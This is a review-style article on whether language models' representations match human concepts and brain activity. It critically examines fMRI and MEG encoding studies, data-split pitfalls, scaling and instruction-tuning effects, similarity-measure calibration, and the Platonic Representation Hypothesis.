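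There is little evidence that language models undergo anything like the shift from a logarithmic to a linear number line that schooling brings in people. In Cacioli's comparison, additional training to follow instructions barely altered the geometry, and the logarithmic line fitted the original Llama-3-8B about as well as the instruction-trained version.

The compression may come from how often numbers appear in text. Cacioli counted six million whole numbers in web pages and found that frequency falls roughly as *n*^(−0.77), which makes 10 about six times as common as 100. According to efficient coding theory, a system with limited capacity should represent common values more finely, and for frequencies near 1/*n* the best arrangement is logarithmic. People also meet small numbers more often, so the same explanation could apply to both people and models. But frequency alone doesn't create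 a number line, since Cacioli found that the vectors of nouns matched to the numbers in frequency were arranged by meaning rather than by how common they were.

This evidence is only correlational, because Cacioli did not change the number frequencies. Fu and colleagues' method of retraining models on altered text could test whether frequency causes the logarithmic line. If a model trained on text in which 100 is as common as 10 still had a logarithmic line, frequency would not be the cause.

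## Predicting brain recordings

Unlike ratings and similarity judgements, brain recordings don't depend on how people understand a question, because participants only read or listen. But the brain also responds to features of language that have little to do with concepts, such as a sentence's length and its position in a story. The main dispute about brain scores is whether language models predict the response to meaning or mostly to these simpler features.

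### An encoding study step by step

One of the most widely used datasets comes from a 2018 study by Francisco Pereira and colleagues, in which ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner. Nine read 96 passages of four sentences each, and six read another 72 passages of three or four sentences. Each sentence stayed on the screen for 4 seconds and was followed by a 4-second pause, with a longer pause between passages.

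Blood flow reacts to a sentence over several seconds, so a statistical model first estimates each voxel's response to each sentence. Researchers then usually keep only voxels in the brain's language regions. To find these regions, they have each person read sentences and strings of nonsense words, and look for a stronger response to the sentences. This leaves 13,553 voxels across the ten people, in a table with one row per sentence and one column per voxel.

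Next, the researcher gives the model each passage up to and including the current sentence. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, computes a vector of 1,600 numbers for each token in each of its 48 layers, and pooling combines a sentence's token vectors into one. For continuous stories, the scanner records an image about every two seconds regardless of where words begin, so the researcher spreads each word's vector over the following seconds in the typical shape of a blood-flow response. Electrodes on the surface of the brain and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field from outside the head, record changes within milliseconds, so the response to each word can be measured separately.

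Ridge regression then fits 1,600 weights for each voxel. In the 96-passage experiment, Hadidi and colleagues held out 12 passages at a time, which left 336 sentences for fitting the weights. They chose the ridge penalty by cross-validation within those 336 sentences. The fitted weights then predict the responses to the 48 held-out sentences. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, averaged over voxels and then over people.

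The last step is to divide the raw correlation by the noise ceiling. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) used a ceiling of 0.32 for the 72-passage experiment, so a raw correlation of 0.16 becomes a brain score of 0.50. That score means half the highest possible correlation but a quarter of the explainable variance, because explained variance is the square of the correlation. The best of the paper's 19 language models scored 0.65, a raw correlation of about 0.21, which explains about 4% of the variation in the voxels' responses. With the same ceiling, a model that explained all of the explainable variance would account for about 10% of the total.

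### From 25 verbs to 43 models

Tom Mitchell and colleagues showed in 2008 that word statistics could predict brain images. They described each of 60 concrete nouns, such as "celery", by how often it appeared near 25 verbs, such as "eat" and "push", in a very large body of text. After fitting a regression to the fMRI images for 58 of the nouns, they predicted images for the other two and checked whether each prediction matched the right noun. The predictions were matched correctly 77% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Later studies replaced the verb counts with static embeddings, and then with vectors from networks that take context into account.

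In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models, from static embeddings to transformers, on the Pereira data and two smaller datasets. In one of the smaller datasets, five people with electrodes on the surface of their brains read 52 eight-word sentences. In the other, five people listened to eight stories in an fMRI scanner. The researchers reported that GPT-2 XL predicted the recordings best overall and accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in the Pereira data. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the recordings better, which the researchers interpreted as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. Untrained transformers also predicted the recordings surprisingly well, which suggested that the design of a transformer is itself somewhat brain-like.

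The study became the most cited of its kind. Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed its three datasets in 2026 and found that most of the original conclusions did not hold up. Their work extended *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, a 2024 paper by much of the same team.

### Shuffled and contiguous splits

The largest problem was the choice of test sentences. Schrimpf and colleagues used a shuffled split, which assigns sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so the first and third sentences of a passage could be in the fitting set while the second was in the test set. A contiguous split instead holds out whole passages, sentences or stories.

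Brain responses a few seconds apart resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the language. With a shuffled split, a model can therefore succeed just by having similar vectors for neighbouring sentences. To measure how much this alone could achieve, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contains no language at all. Each sentence gets its own position in a long list of numbers, and each vector is then blurred into the neighbouring positions from the same passage. For the second sentence of a four-sentence passage, the vector might be

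(0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), followed by zeros for every other passage

The vectors for the first and third sentences overlap with the vector for the second. If those two sentences are in the fitting set, the regression predicts the second sentence's response from theirs. If the whole passage is held out, the regression has no data on these four positions and can only predict the average response, so the model scores zero.

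With shuffled splits, this model matched or beat GPT-2 XL on all three datasets. GPT-2 XL was never significantly better with any of the three pooling methods, with or without a penalty on the weights. With contiguous splits, GPT-2 XL's scores fell but stayed above zero, so it still predicts some of the brain response to new passages.

The shuffled split also changed which layers looked best. On the Pereira data, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers scored highest with shuffled splits, while its middle layers scored highest with contiguous splits. Across the 48 layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.60 to −0.86, depending on the pooling method. Using shuffled splits could therefore nearly reverse conclusions about which layers are most brain-like.

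Hadidi and colleagues identified seven other studies that used shuffled splits, and only one of the eight clearly said so. A reader who can't find out how a study of continuous language chose its test items should not rely on its brain scores.

### Position and word rate

Contiguous splits don't rule out every simple explanation. Hadidi and colleagues built a second baseline from position and word rate. For the Pereira data, four numbers encode each sentence's position in the passage and a fifth gives its word count. For the electrode data, where every sentence has eight words, the baseline encodes only each word's position. For the stories, it combines the number of words in each two-second stretch with a signal that rises at the start of the story and then levels off.

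They then calculated how much of the variance that GPT-2 XL explains is also explained by the baselines. For the Pereira data, they added static GloVe vectors to position and word rate, because this improved the baseline:

| Dataset | Share explained by closeness in time (shuffled splits) | Share explained by simple baseline (contiguous splits) | Where GPT-2 XL significantly improved on the simple baseline |
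|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira passages, fMRI | Over 80% | Over 85% (with GloVe) | 3.4% of voxels |
| Sentences, electrodes | Over 50% | Over 80% | 4.7% of electrodes |
| Stories, fMRI | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | None of 60 regions |

The results were similar for three other language models, including one from the Llama 3.2 family. In every dataset, position and word rate accounted for over 98% of the variance explained by an untrained copy of GPT-2 XL, and the untrained model added nothing significant beyond them. Its ability to predict brain recordings is therefore not evidence that the transformer architecture is brain-like.

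The trained model's results are harder to interpret. Activity at many of the electrodes rises through a sentence as the reader puts its meaning together. A baseline that counts words will predict that rise, but so would a model that represented the growing meaning. As Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge, the shared variance can't distinguish between these explanations. The figure for the stories is also unstable, because GPT-2 XL explained almost none of the variance there.

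GPT-2 XL still predicted the Pereira data significantly better than the combined baseline with two of the three pooling methods. Contextual models also consistently beat static embeddings on all three datasets, as Schrimpf and colleagues had reported. But position and word rate alone rivalled the contextual models on the electrode data and beat them on the stories, so a contextual model may beat GloVe partly because its vectors encode where in the text a word occurs.

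### Does better prediction of words mean better prediction of brains?

The link between next-word prediction and brain scores, the result that most influenced theories of the brain, also depended on the shuffled splits. Hadidi and colleagues used the original measurements of next-word prediction for 36 of the models. With contiguous splits, the correlation with brain scores was significant only if they included the two static embeddings, which do badly at both tasks. Two outliers can produce a correlation even if the other 34 points show no pattern. Among the 34 contextual models alone, the correlation was not significant in any dataset.

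Two related findings also disappeared. Schrimpf and colleagues had found that models that read from left to right, like GPT-2, predicted the brain better than models that use context on both sides, like BERT. With contiguous splits and the best pooling method for each model, the left-to-right models had no consistent advantage. Much of their apparent lead on the Pereira data came from last-token pooling. With that method, they were significantly better in 51% of pairwise comparisons, but in fewer than 10% with either of the other two. Model rankings were also no longer consistent across datasets. When static embeddings were excluded and all models used the same pooling method, only one of nine correlations between datasets was significant.

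These datasets are small and noisy, and two of them have only five participants, so the absence of a correlation is weak evidence against a link. It does show that the original evidence for the link was inadequate.

### How far the criticism reaches

Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these three datasets and say their findings do not imply that the whole field has failed. They reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found shuffled splits in only one. They also say their analysis may underrate language models, because large models overfit more easily when there are few sentences and because the language regions may be unusually easy to predict from position and word rate. Many recent studies have people listen to hours of engaging stories, which provide far more data than short passages.

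In *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025), Nastase, a neuroscientist who studies brain responses to stories, called an earlier version of their paper "unequivocally correct" about the methodological mistakes but worried that readers would use it to dismiss encoding models altogether. He pointed out that other groups had found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores in larger datasets. Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King found it in fMRI recordings of 100 people and MEG recordings of 95, and Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth found it in a few people who had each listened to five hours of stories. Many fMRI studies since 2016 had also included word rate as a baseline.

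Nastase also questioned the choice of voxels. The test for language regions selects voxels that respond strongly to all sentences, but an encoding model can only predict differences between sentences. A voxel with a high, uniform response would pass the test but have no differences for the model to predict. Other studies have found good predictions well outside these regions. The published paper lists this as a limitation. Its title also became more cautious. "Illusions of alignment", which "emerge" from poor methods, became "Spurious alignment", which "can emerge" from them.

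The criticism of the 2021 results is convincing, but other studies provide better support for the link between next-word prediction and brain scores. Even a reliable link would not show that the brain works by predicting words, because a model that predicts text better probably also represents topics, grammar and word meanings better, and any of these could improve its brain score. Brain scores also tend to rise with model size, which makes the cause even harder to identify.

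### A stricter test that no model passed

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains*, went further and required models to pass four tests at once. First, a model's vectors had to predict the recordings better than simple baselines and altered versions of the vectors, such as time-shifted ones. Second, the pattern of the model's scores across brain areas had to resemble the pattern one brain area shows with the others. Third, removing one kind of information, such as how surprising each word is, had to harm predictions of the matching brain responses more than predictions of other responses. Fourth, the scores had to approach the level of agreement between repeated brain recordings. Jia applied the tests to MEG and electrode recordings, and none of the 146 final comparisons passed any of them.

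The starting scores were too poor for this to be strong evidence against language models. Of the 414 comparisons in the first test, only 35 had a positive raw score before any controls. In the other 379, the model's predictions were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the held-out recordings, so there was no success for the controls to explain away. Jia reports that 196 comparisons beat the simple baselines, but at least 161 of those must have had raw scores of zero or below.

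Jia checked that the method could detect an artificial signal and that the recordings were reliable. The recordings also contained detectable responses to word onsets and, where the audio was available, to loudness. These checks show that the data and software work, but not that the procedure could detect when language models predict brain recordings as well as they usually do. The analysis covered only small models, up to 1.7 billion parameters, and 378 of the 414 comparisons came from a single MEG dataset. The framework could be useful for a dataset on which models already achieve clearly positive scores.

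### What the scores reflect in three languages

If models do predict brain activity under better conditions, the next question is which information they use. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 49 English speakers, 35 Mandarin speakers and 28 French speakers, who each listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language for about an hour and a half. The researchers divided the brain into 416 regions and held out one of nine scanning runs at a time for testing, so nearby moments could not be in both the fitting and test sets.

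A multilingual version of BERT significantly predicted activity in many of the same regions in all three languages, including areas well outside the classical language regions. The raw correlations were tiny, but with this many people and this much data, even a very small effect can be very reliable. Averaged over large brain networks, the highest correlations ranged from 0.016 to 0.038, and 0.038 corresponds to about 0.14% of the variance.

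Static fastText vectors predicted the recordings as well as BERT or slightly better. Because these models were trained separately, Yang and colleagues also compared BERT's own input vectors, which contain no context, with its last layer. The last layer predicted better and explained unique variance in 46 of the 416 regions, while the input vectors did so in none. Context therefore improves prediction somewhat, but the regions where it helped weren't particularly those associated with understanding context.

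Some earlier studies found that deeper model layers match brain regions that process language at later stages, as if the two systems had the same sequence of stages. Yang and colleagues found no such progression in any of the three languages. For most pairs of layers, both layers predicted most regions about equally well, although the layers' vectors differed considerably from one another. The scores also did not track how well each layer could predict missing words. The researchers conclude that much of the agreement probably comes from information about word meaning that persists through all the layers.

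That is the most plausible reading, with two reservations. First, BERT received only the current sentence as context, about 15 words on average, so the study could not detect any benefit from including earlier sentences in the story. Second, the highest scores were in the primary auditory cortex, which processes sound. Spreading word vectors over time produces larger values when someone speaks faster, and the study's methods include no baseline for word rate. Some of the apparent effect of word meaning may therefore come from the pace of speech, though this is less likely in regions far from the auditory cortex.

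Parra tested whether brain scores depend on training on human language by running the Pereira sentences through three transformers trained on protein data. These models did not predict the brain responses, so a transformer's design and training to fill in gaps are not enough without training on language. Removing the position information from ordinary language models lowered their brain scores by up to 0.4. Parra attributes this drop to the loss of sentence structure, but sentence length may explain part of it. Sentence length alone predicts responses in this dataset, and the position information in left-to-right models may have reflected it, because the study averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence and the average of the position information depends on the number of tokens.

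A single brain score can't separate these influences. *Back to the Feature* takes a more detailed approach to electrode recordings of people listening to a story. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each model vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, and then finds the features that best predict each recording. These features differed between the temporal and frontal language areas, and between the periods before and after a word began. Without the autoencoder, the same dimensions had seemed to matter everywhere, because each number in an ordinary model vector mixes several kinds of information.

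### Where models and brains diverge

Prediction errors can also show where a model differs from the brain. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-2 XL, with contiguous splits, to predict MEG recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time. The researchers took the 100 sentences with the largest errors and 100 with small errors, and had GPT-3 propose differences between the two groups. A second model checked the proposals on other sentences. The best-supported differences concerned social and emotional content and physical interaction with the surroundings. Recordings of one person listening to other stories gave similar results.

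Training GPT-2 XL further on questions about social situations improved its predictions, more so for words with social content, about 200 to 250 milliseconds after the word appeared. Training on questions about everyday physical tasks did the same for physical words. These results fit the view that the model lacked some of the relevant knowledge. But the study's squared errors also grow with the size of the brain's response, so if emotional sentences produce larger or more variable responses, they will have larger errors even when the model represents them well.

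In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) compared people and models on each of ten dimensions of meaning. They used MEG to record a Mandarin speaker telling eight stories and 22 people listening to them. Another 20 people rated the 766 nouns and verbs in the stories on dimensions such as space, motor content, animacy, emotion and socialness. Five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated the same words, so the study tested the models' answers rather than their internal vectors.

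The researchers used the ratings to predict the speaker's brain activity, and then used those predictions to predict the listeners' activity, while controlling for the sound of the speech. Overall, every model's ratings worked about as well as the human ones. The agreement was less close for how the ten dimensions related to each other across brain regions, though it was higher for the later GPT models than for GPT-3.5. Hong and colleagues report the largest differences from people for animacy, emotion and socialness, and suggest that text alone doesn't fully convey these aspects of experience.

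The evidence is different for each of the three dimensions. Animacy was furthest from its human position when the researchers placed all ten dimensions in a common space. For emotion, the evidence comes mainly from a measure of overlap:

overlap = *R*²(human ratings) / *R*²(human ratings and one model dimension together)

If human ratings explain 2.0% of the variance and adding a model's emotion ratings raises this to 2.2%, the overlap is 0.91. Emotion had the lowest overlap and showed no improvement from the oldest model to the newest. But a low overlap means that the model's ratings helped predict brain activity that the human ratings did not. This shows that the two sets of ratings differ, but it is odd evidence that models fail to capture emotion. That conclusion also fits poorly with GPT-4's close agreement with people on how pleasant words are. No model's animacy ratings added significantly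 to the prediction from human ratings, so the two measures give different results for animacy. For socialness, only the ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o added significantly.

Both studies point to social and emotional content despite using different languages, models and methods, so the idea deserves further testing. Neither shows that a model lacks the concepts. The more secure result from Hong and colleagues is that two sets of ratings can predict brain activity equally well overall even when their dimensions are organised differently.

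### Removing brain alignment from a model

Most of this research measures agreement without changing it. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tried to remove it to see what else the model lost. They used three small models, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, and fMRI recordings of people reading *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio show. They added a component to each model and trained that component to predict the recordings from the model's vectors. At the same time, they trained the rest of the model so that its vectors became less useful for this prediction, while continuing to train it to predict words.

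As a control, the researchers trained other copies the same way but with the brain images in the wrong order, much as Rahbar trained models toward shuffled brain data. They compared only pairs of models in which the real training significantly lowered the brain score without significantly harming word prediction on the same text. They tested both models in each pair on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language.

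Overall, the models with less brain alignment won significantly fewer of these comparisons. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2 it fell just short of significance with the *Harry Potter* recordings (*p* = 0.055) and was inconsistent with the radio stories, where the training had removed less of the alignment. The models with less alignment also did worse on average in each separate area, such as grammar and meaning, but none of these differences was significant. Models trained to increase their brain alignment did better than the control models, but they didn't always beat the models before the extra training.

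Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, but their experiment shows only that the information that predicts brain responses overlaps with information the models need for language tasks. That is more than a correlation between brain scores and test results could show, but it doesn't show that resemblance to the brain matters in itself. Brain responses to a text depend on its words, grammar and topic, so training a model to hide whatever predicts those responses will also hide some of what it needs to process language. The control can't rule this explanation out, because shuffled brain images have no real connection with the text and so give the training little to remove. A better control would remove something else that depends on the text and is equally easy to predict, such as the topic of each passage or the length of its words. If that harmed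 performance on language tasks as much, the harm would not be specific to removing brain alignment.

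## How agreement changes with model size and training

We might expect larger models to organise concepts more as people do, because they usually predict text better. Some results fit this expectation. For example, larger versions of BERT match colour space better than smaller ones. But larger models usually also learn from more text, have wider vectors and more layers, and get more post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Some of these differences, such as wider vectors and extra layers, can raise a score even if concepts are organised no differently.

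### Size and instruction tuning in 77 open models

Studdiford and colleagues tried to separate these influences, using models with about 100 million to 42 billion parameters. Considered one at a time, several properties correlated positively with the match to the human triplet structure, measured by Procrustes *R*². The correlation was 0.45 for parameter count, 0.41 for the number of layers, 0.54 for vector length and 0.33 for the amount of training text. Models with instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good answers, also matched people better.

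When all the properties went into one regression, instruction tuning was the strongest predictor and parameter count made no significant contribution of its own. Size could still matter, because the number and width of a model's layers largely determine its parameter count, and width did contribute. Comparing models within a family is simpler. These are the *R*² scores for Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5:

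| Model | Without instruction tuning | With instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.36 | 0.49 |

Gemma 3's score barely changed between 4 and 27 billion parameters, but instruction tuning tripled it. Studdiford and colleagues conclude that post-training brings models' representations closer to people's. But they measured answers to prompts, and a model without instruction tuning may just be bad at answering questions. Two unrelated clouds of random points would score about 0.16. Chance is probably lower for real data, which are less evenly spread, but scores near 0.1 still suggest that some of these models hardly did the task.

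The scores at successive stages of post-training fit this explanation. OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, rose from 0.18 to 0.35 after supervised fine-tuning, the stage that first teaches a model to answer requests. Training on preferences between answers added only 0.01. (The Llama figures for these stages seem to be mislabelled. The 0.358 listed for the base model is the score that the paper's full ranking gives to Tulu 3, a post-trained version.)

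Evidence from models' vectors is mixed on the effect of post-training. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) used RSA to compare 23 models with fMRI recordings, and reported that similarity increased with model size, more training data and post-training. However, the review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites another study in which scaling increased the match with the brain but instruction tuning did not.

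Studdiford and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. It scored 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but matched the human structure less well than some open models with much lower benchmark scores. We can't extend the trend among open models to today's frontier models, because parameter count accounts for only about 20% of the variation in agreement (0.45²) and the one frontier model in the study didn't continue the trend. However, a single model tested with a single prompt doesn't show that agreement declines at the frontier. Static fastText vectors did notably well for such a small, simple model, which suggests that co-occurrence statistics already capture much of what this test measures and leave less for a stronger model to add.

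### Brain scores and model size

Brain recordings provide better evidence for an effect of size. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) used recordings of three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. They compared six models from Meta's OPT family, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Up to about 30 billion parameters, predictions of brain responses to held-out stories improved roughly with the logarithm of model size, by about 4.4% for each tenfold increase. That is enough to raise a correlation of 0.100 to 0.104. Fitting the regression on ten times as many stories improved the smallest model's predictions by 122%, so the amount of brain data mattered far more than model size.

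Antonello and colleagues attribute the plateau above 30 billion parameters to the regression. Because blood flow responds slowly, they entered each vector at four different delays, which quadruples the number of predictors. The 30-billion-parameter model has vectors of 7,168 numbers, giving 28,672 predictors, and the next larger model has vectors of 9,216 numbers, giving 36,864. The regression for the larger model therefore has more predictors than data points, of which there are only about 33,000. The plateau may thus be weak evidence about the models themselves.

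Model size had a similar effect on how well models predicted recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, recorded epilepsy patients listening to a half-hour podcast. Across four model families, predictions again improved with the logarithm of size, then levelled off at around 7 billion parameters. The researchers also compared four models, from 125 million to 20 billion parameters, that were trained on the same text. The larger models did significantly better at about a third of the 160 electrodes. The 20-billion-parameter model splits text into tokens differently from the others, so size wasn't quite the only difference.

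The podcast had only about 5,000 words, and the researchers suggest that the largest models' advantage may lie in rare constructions that hardly occurred in it. They also found that the best layer depended on model size. The smallest of the four models predicted best about three quarters of the way through its layers, while the largest did so in its first quarter for most electrodes. Using the same relative depth for every model avoids picking the best layer, but it would therefore put some sizes at a disadvantage.

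### Controlling for the width of the vectors

Hong, Wang and colleagues checked the effect of width by reducing every model's vectors to 50 dimensions. Predictions got much worse, but larger models still did better than smaller ones. However, they computed the 50 dimensions separately for the fitting data and the test data. The same numbered dimension may therefore be a different direction in each set, so weights fitted to the first set may not work on the second. This probably explains some of the drop and makes the control hard to interpret.

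Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) compared trained language models with untrained copies in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*. The copies have vectors of the same width, so any advantage of the trained models should come from learning. They tested Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters on three sets of reading times and two of fMRI recordings, at four depths in each model. On four of the five datasets, wider untrained models predicted the data better than narrower ones at every depth. This is possible because a random network mixes the words of its context in thousands of arbitrary ways, and a regression can pick out the useful ones. The trained models' advantage shrank as model size increased, significantly in 14 of 20 tests, and fell to zero on three datasets.

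Lin and colleagues suggest that language models may be substantially misaligned with how people process sentences, and more so as the models get larger. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that width inflates scores. Subtracting one correlation from another can't show whether trained and untrained models predict the same part of the data. Testing that would require fitting both together. For the Pereira sentences, the study also used Schrimpf and colleagues' shuffled data splits, which can inflate the scores of both untrained and trained models.

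Another solution is to take the same number of units from every model. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) chose the units that responded more strongly to sentences than to strings of non-words, the same test neuroscientists use to find language regions in the brain. They tested eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on five sets of brain recordings, with whole stories or topics held out. Model size did not reliably predict the brain score when the number of units was fixed.

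This may not contradict the growth that Antonello and colleagues found, because they averaged over the whole cortex, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues looked only at language regions. If larger models mainly encode more information about people, places and events, the benefit could appear outside the language regions.

### When the match appears during training

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested 34 versions of each model saved during training. Brain scores stayed at the untrained level for roughly the first 128 million tokens, rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion and then levelled off, although training continued to 300 billion. The curves were much the same for models of very different sizes. Most of what the models learned about text therefore came after their match with the language regions had stopped improving.

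The brain scores followed the models' grammatical ability more closely than their performance on tests of world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving. The researchers conclude that the brain's language regions mainly encode linguistic form. The timing is consistent with this conclusion, but many abilities improve early in training, so similar timing is weak evidence about which ability explains the brain scores.

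The relation between model predictions and human reading times also changed during training. At first, the words that a model predicted poorly tended to be the ones people read slowly. This match weakened as the models became better than people at predicting text.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models represent things more similarly as they improve, even when one model learns from text and another from images. They propose that these representations are approaching the same statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of an ideal reality. If human concepts also reflect the same reality that models learn from, better models might come closer to people too.

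Their evidence includes 1,024 images from Wikipedia with captions. A vision model processes the images and a language model the captions. For each item *i*, the researcher finds the *k* nearest other items in each model's space and counts how many appear on both lists, *N*ᴬ and *N*ᴮ:

mutual neighbour score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)| / *k*

With *k* = 10, if two of the ten images closest to a lighthouse image have captions among the ten closest to the lighthouse's caption, the score for that item is 0.2. Unrelated models would average *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better had higher scores with vision models.

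### Calibrating for width and depth

Gröger and colleagues showed that bigger networks can score higher when their representations are compared, without being more alike. Wider vectors raise the scores expected by chance on CKA and related measures. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, so deeper networks have more chances of a good match. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

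Their calibration corrects both problems by applying the shuffling control used for human data. They keep the best score from all pairs of layers. Then they shuffle the items in one model 200 times, using the same new order for all its layers, and keep the best score each time. The threshold is the 191st of the 201 scores (the real one and the 200 shuffled ones), sorted from lowest to highest. They then rescale the real score so that anything up to the threshold counts as zero and a perfect match stays at 1.

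Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30, while a larger one has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.45. The calibrated score is 0.10/0.70 = 0.14 for the small model and 0.05/0.55 = 0.09 for the larger one, so the larger model had the higher raw score only because its chance level was higher.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA scores and how well the language model predicted text was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for mutual neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that as models improve, they converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall layout of the space.

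### How much agreement remains

The agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 items, the ten nearest are the closest 1%, and the nearest item to a car may be any other vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items and kept *k*, the number of neighbours compared, at 10. The score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while scores for pairs of models that both processed images, or both processed text, remained stable. In the larger collection, a car's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model. The score held up when *k* grew in proportion to the collection.

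Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that vision and language models share broad categories but organise things within those categories differently. They also report that, even in the original test, the benefit of better language models levels off for recent ones.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the remaining agreement is only local. The study connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models shared. After calibration, this overlap also generally increased with model capability. The trend was weaker when the shared links also had to match in length. The paper concludes that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances. However, the tree is partly local, because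 it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and those make up at least half of its links.

Newer evidence points to a closer match in at least one respect. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) assigns each word the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mostly aligned these vectors between vision and language models. Adding a rotated word vector from a text-only model to a vision–language model's representation of part of an image changed what that model reported seeing there. This shows that the match can affect behaviour, which similarity scores can't show. However, these vectors are the directions that lead models to name things, and they could match even if the models arrange images and captions differently.

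Similarity between models can also arise without training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. The untrained models may score high because they share a design and receive the same text, and their score would be further inflated if it wasn't corrected for chance.

### From agreement among models to agreement with people

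The Platonic hypothesis concerns models, and convergence among them would say surprisingly little about people. Suppose the distances in models A and B correlate at 0.95, and those in A correlate with human distances at 0.50. The correlation between B and people must then lie within

0.95 × 0.50 ± √((1 − 0.95²)(1 − 0.50²))

which is anywhere from 0.20 to 0.75. Two models could also become more alike by learning the same features of web text, including ones that have no counterpart in human concepts.

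Chance scores are also a problem in comparisons with people. For 128 concepts and a human space with 30 effective dimensions, the formula of Shi and colleagues gives an average chance CKA of 0.19 for a model with 20 effective dimensions and 0.39 for one with 80. An apparent improvement with model size could therefore come entirely from a difference in effective dimensions. Studdiford and colleagues largely avoided this problem by fitting every model's answers into the same 30 dimensions and not choosing among layers.

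Mutual neighbours would be a useful measure for human data too, provided there are enough concepts. Among 128 objects, the ten nearest to a badger are the closest 8%, so a model could score fairly well just by grouping animals together. Among all 1,854 THINGS objects, the ten nearest are the closest 0.5%, so the model would have to place the badger nearest the particular animals people consider most like it.

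## What agreement can show about sharing concepts

If a model passed that test, every object's nearest neighbours in its space would be the ones people would choose. Whether the model would then share people's concepts depends on what a concept is, which philosophers have long debated.

### Concepts as positions in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland held that a concept is a region in the space of a brain's possible activity patterns, and that nearby regions have similar contents. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that under this view, called state-space semantics, two minds can be compared only if they share a space. Two brains have different numbers of neurons with different connections, so it is unclear what would make a position in one brain's space the same as a position in the other's.

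Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, argued that two systems represent things the same way if the distances among their representations are the same, even if their axes don't match, so one can compare them by correlating these distances. This is essentially RSA, which neuroscientists adopted under that name ten years later. They tried the method on small networks that learned to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the light measurements in four formats. Networks that used the same format but started from different random weights had distances that correlated above 0.87. Across three of the formats, the correlations were still above 0.8.

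The experiment shows that different kinds of systems can be compared, but it gives less evidence about why they agree, because two of those three formats had almost identical distances before any training and all the networks learned from the same colour labels.

Conceptual-role theories also hold that a concept gets its content from its relations to other concepts. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this idea to language models in 2022. According to *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), Piantadosi and Hill argue that the models capture important aspects of meaning, provided that meaning comes from relations among internal states and not from a system's design or training.

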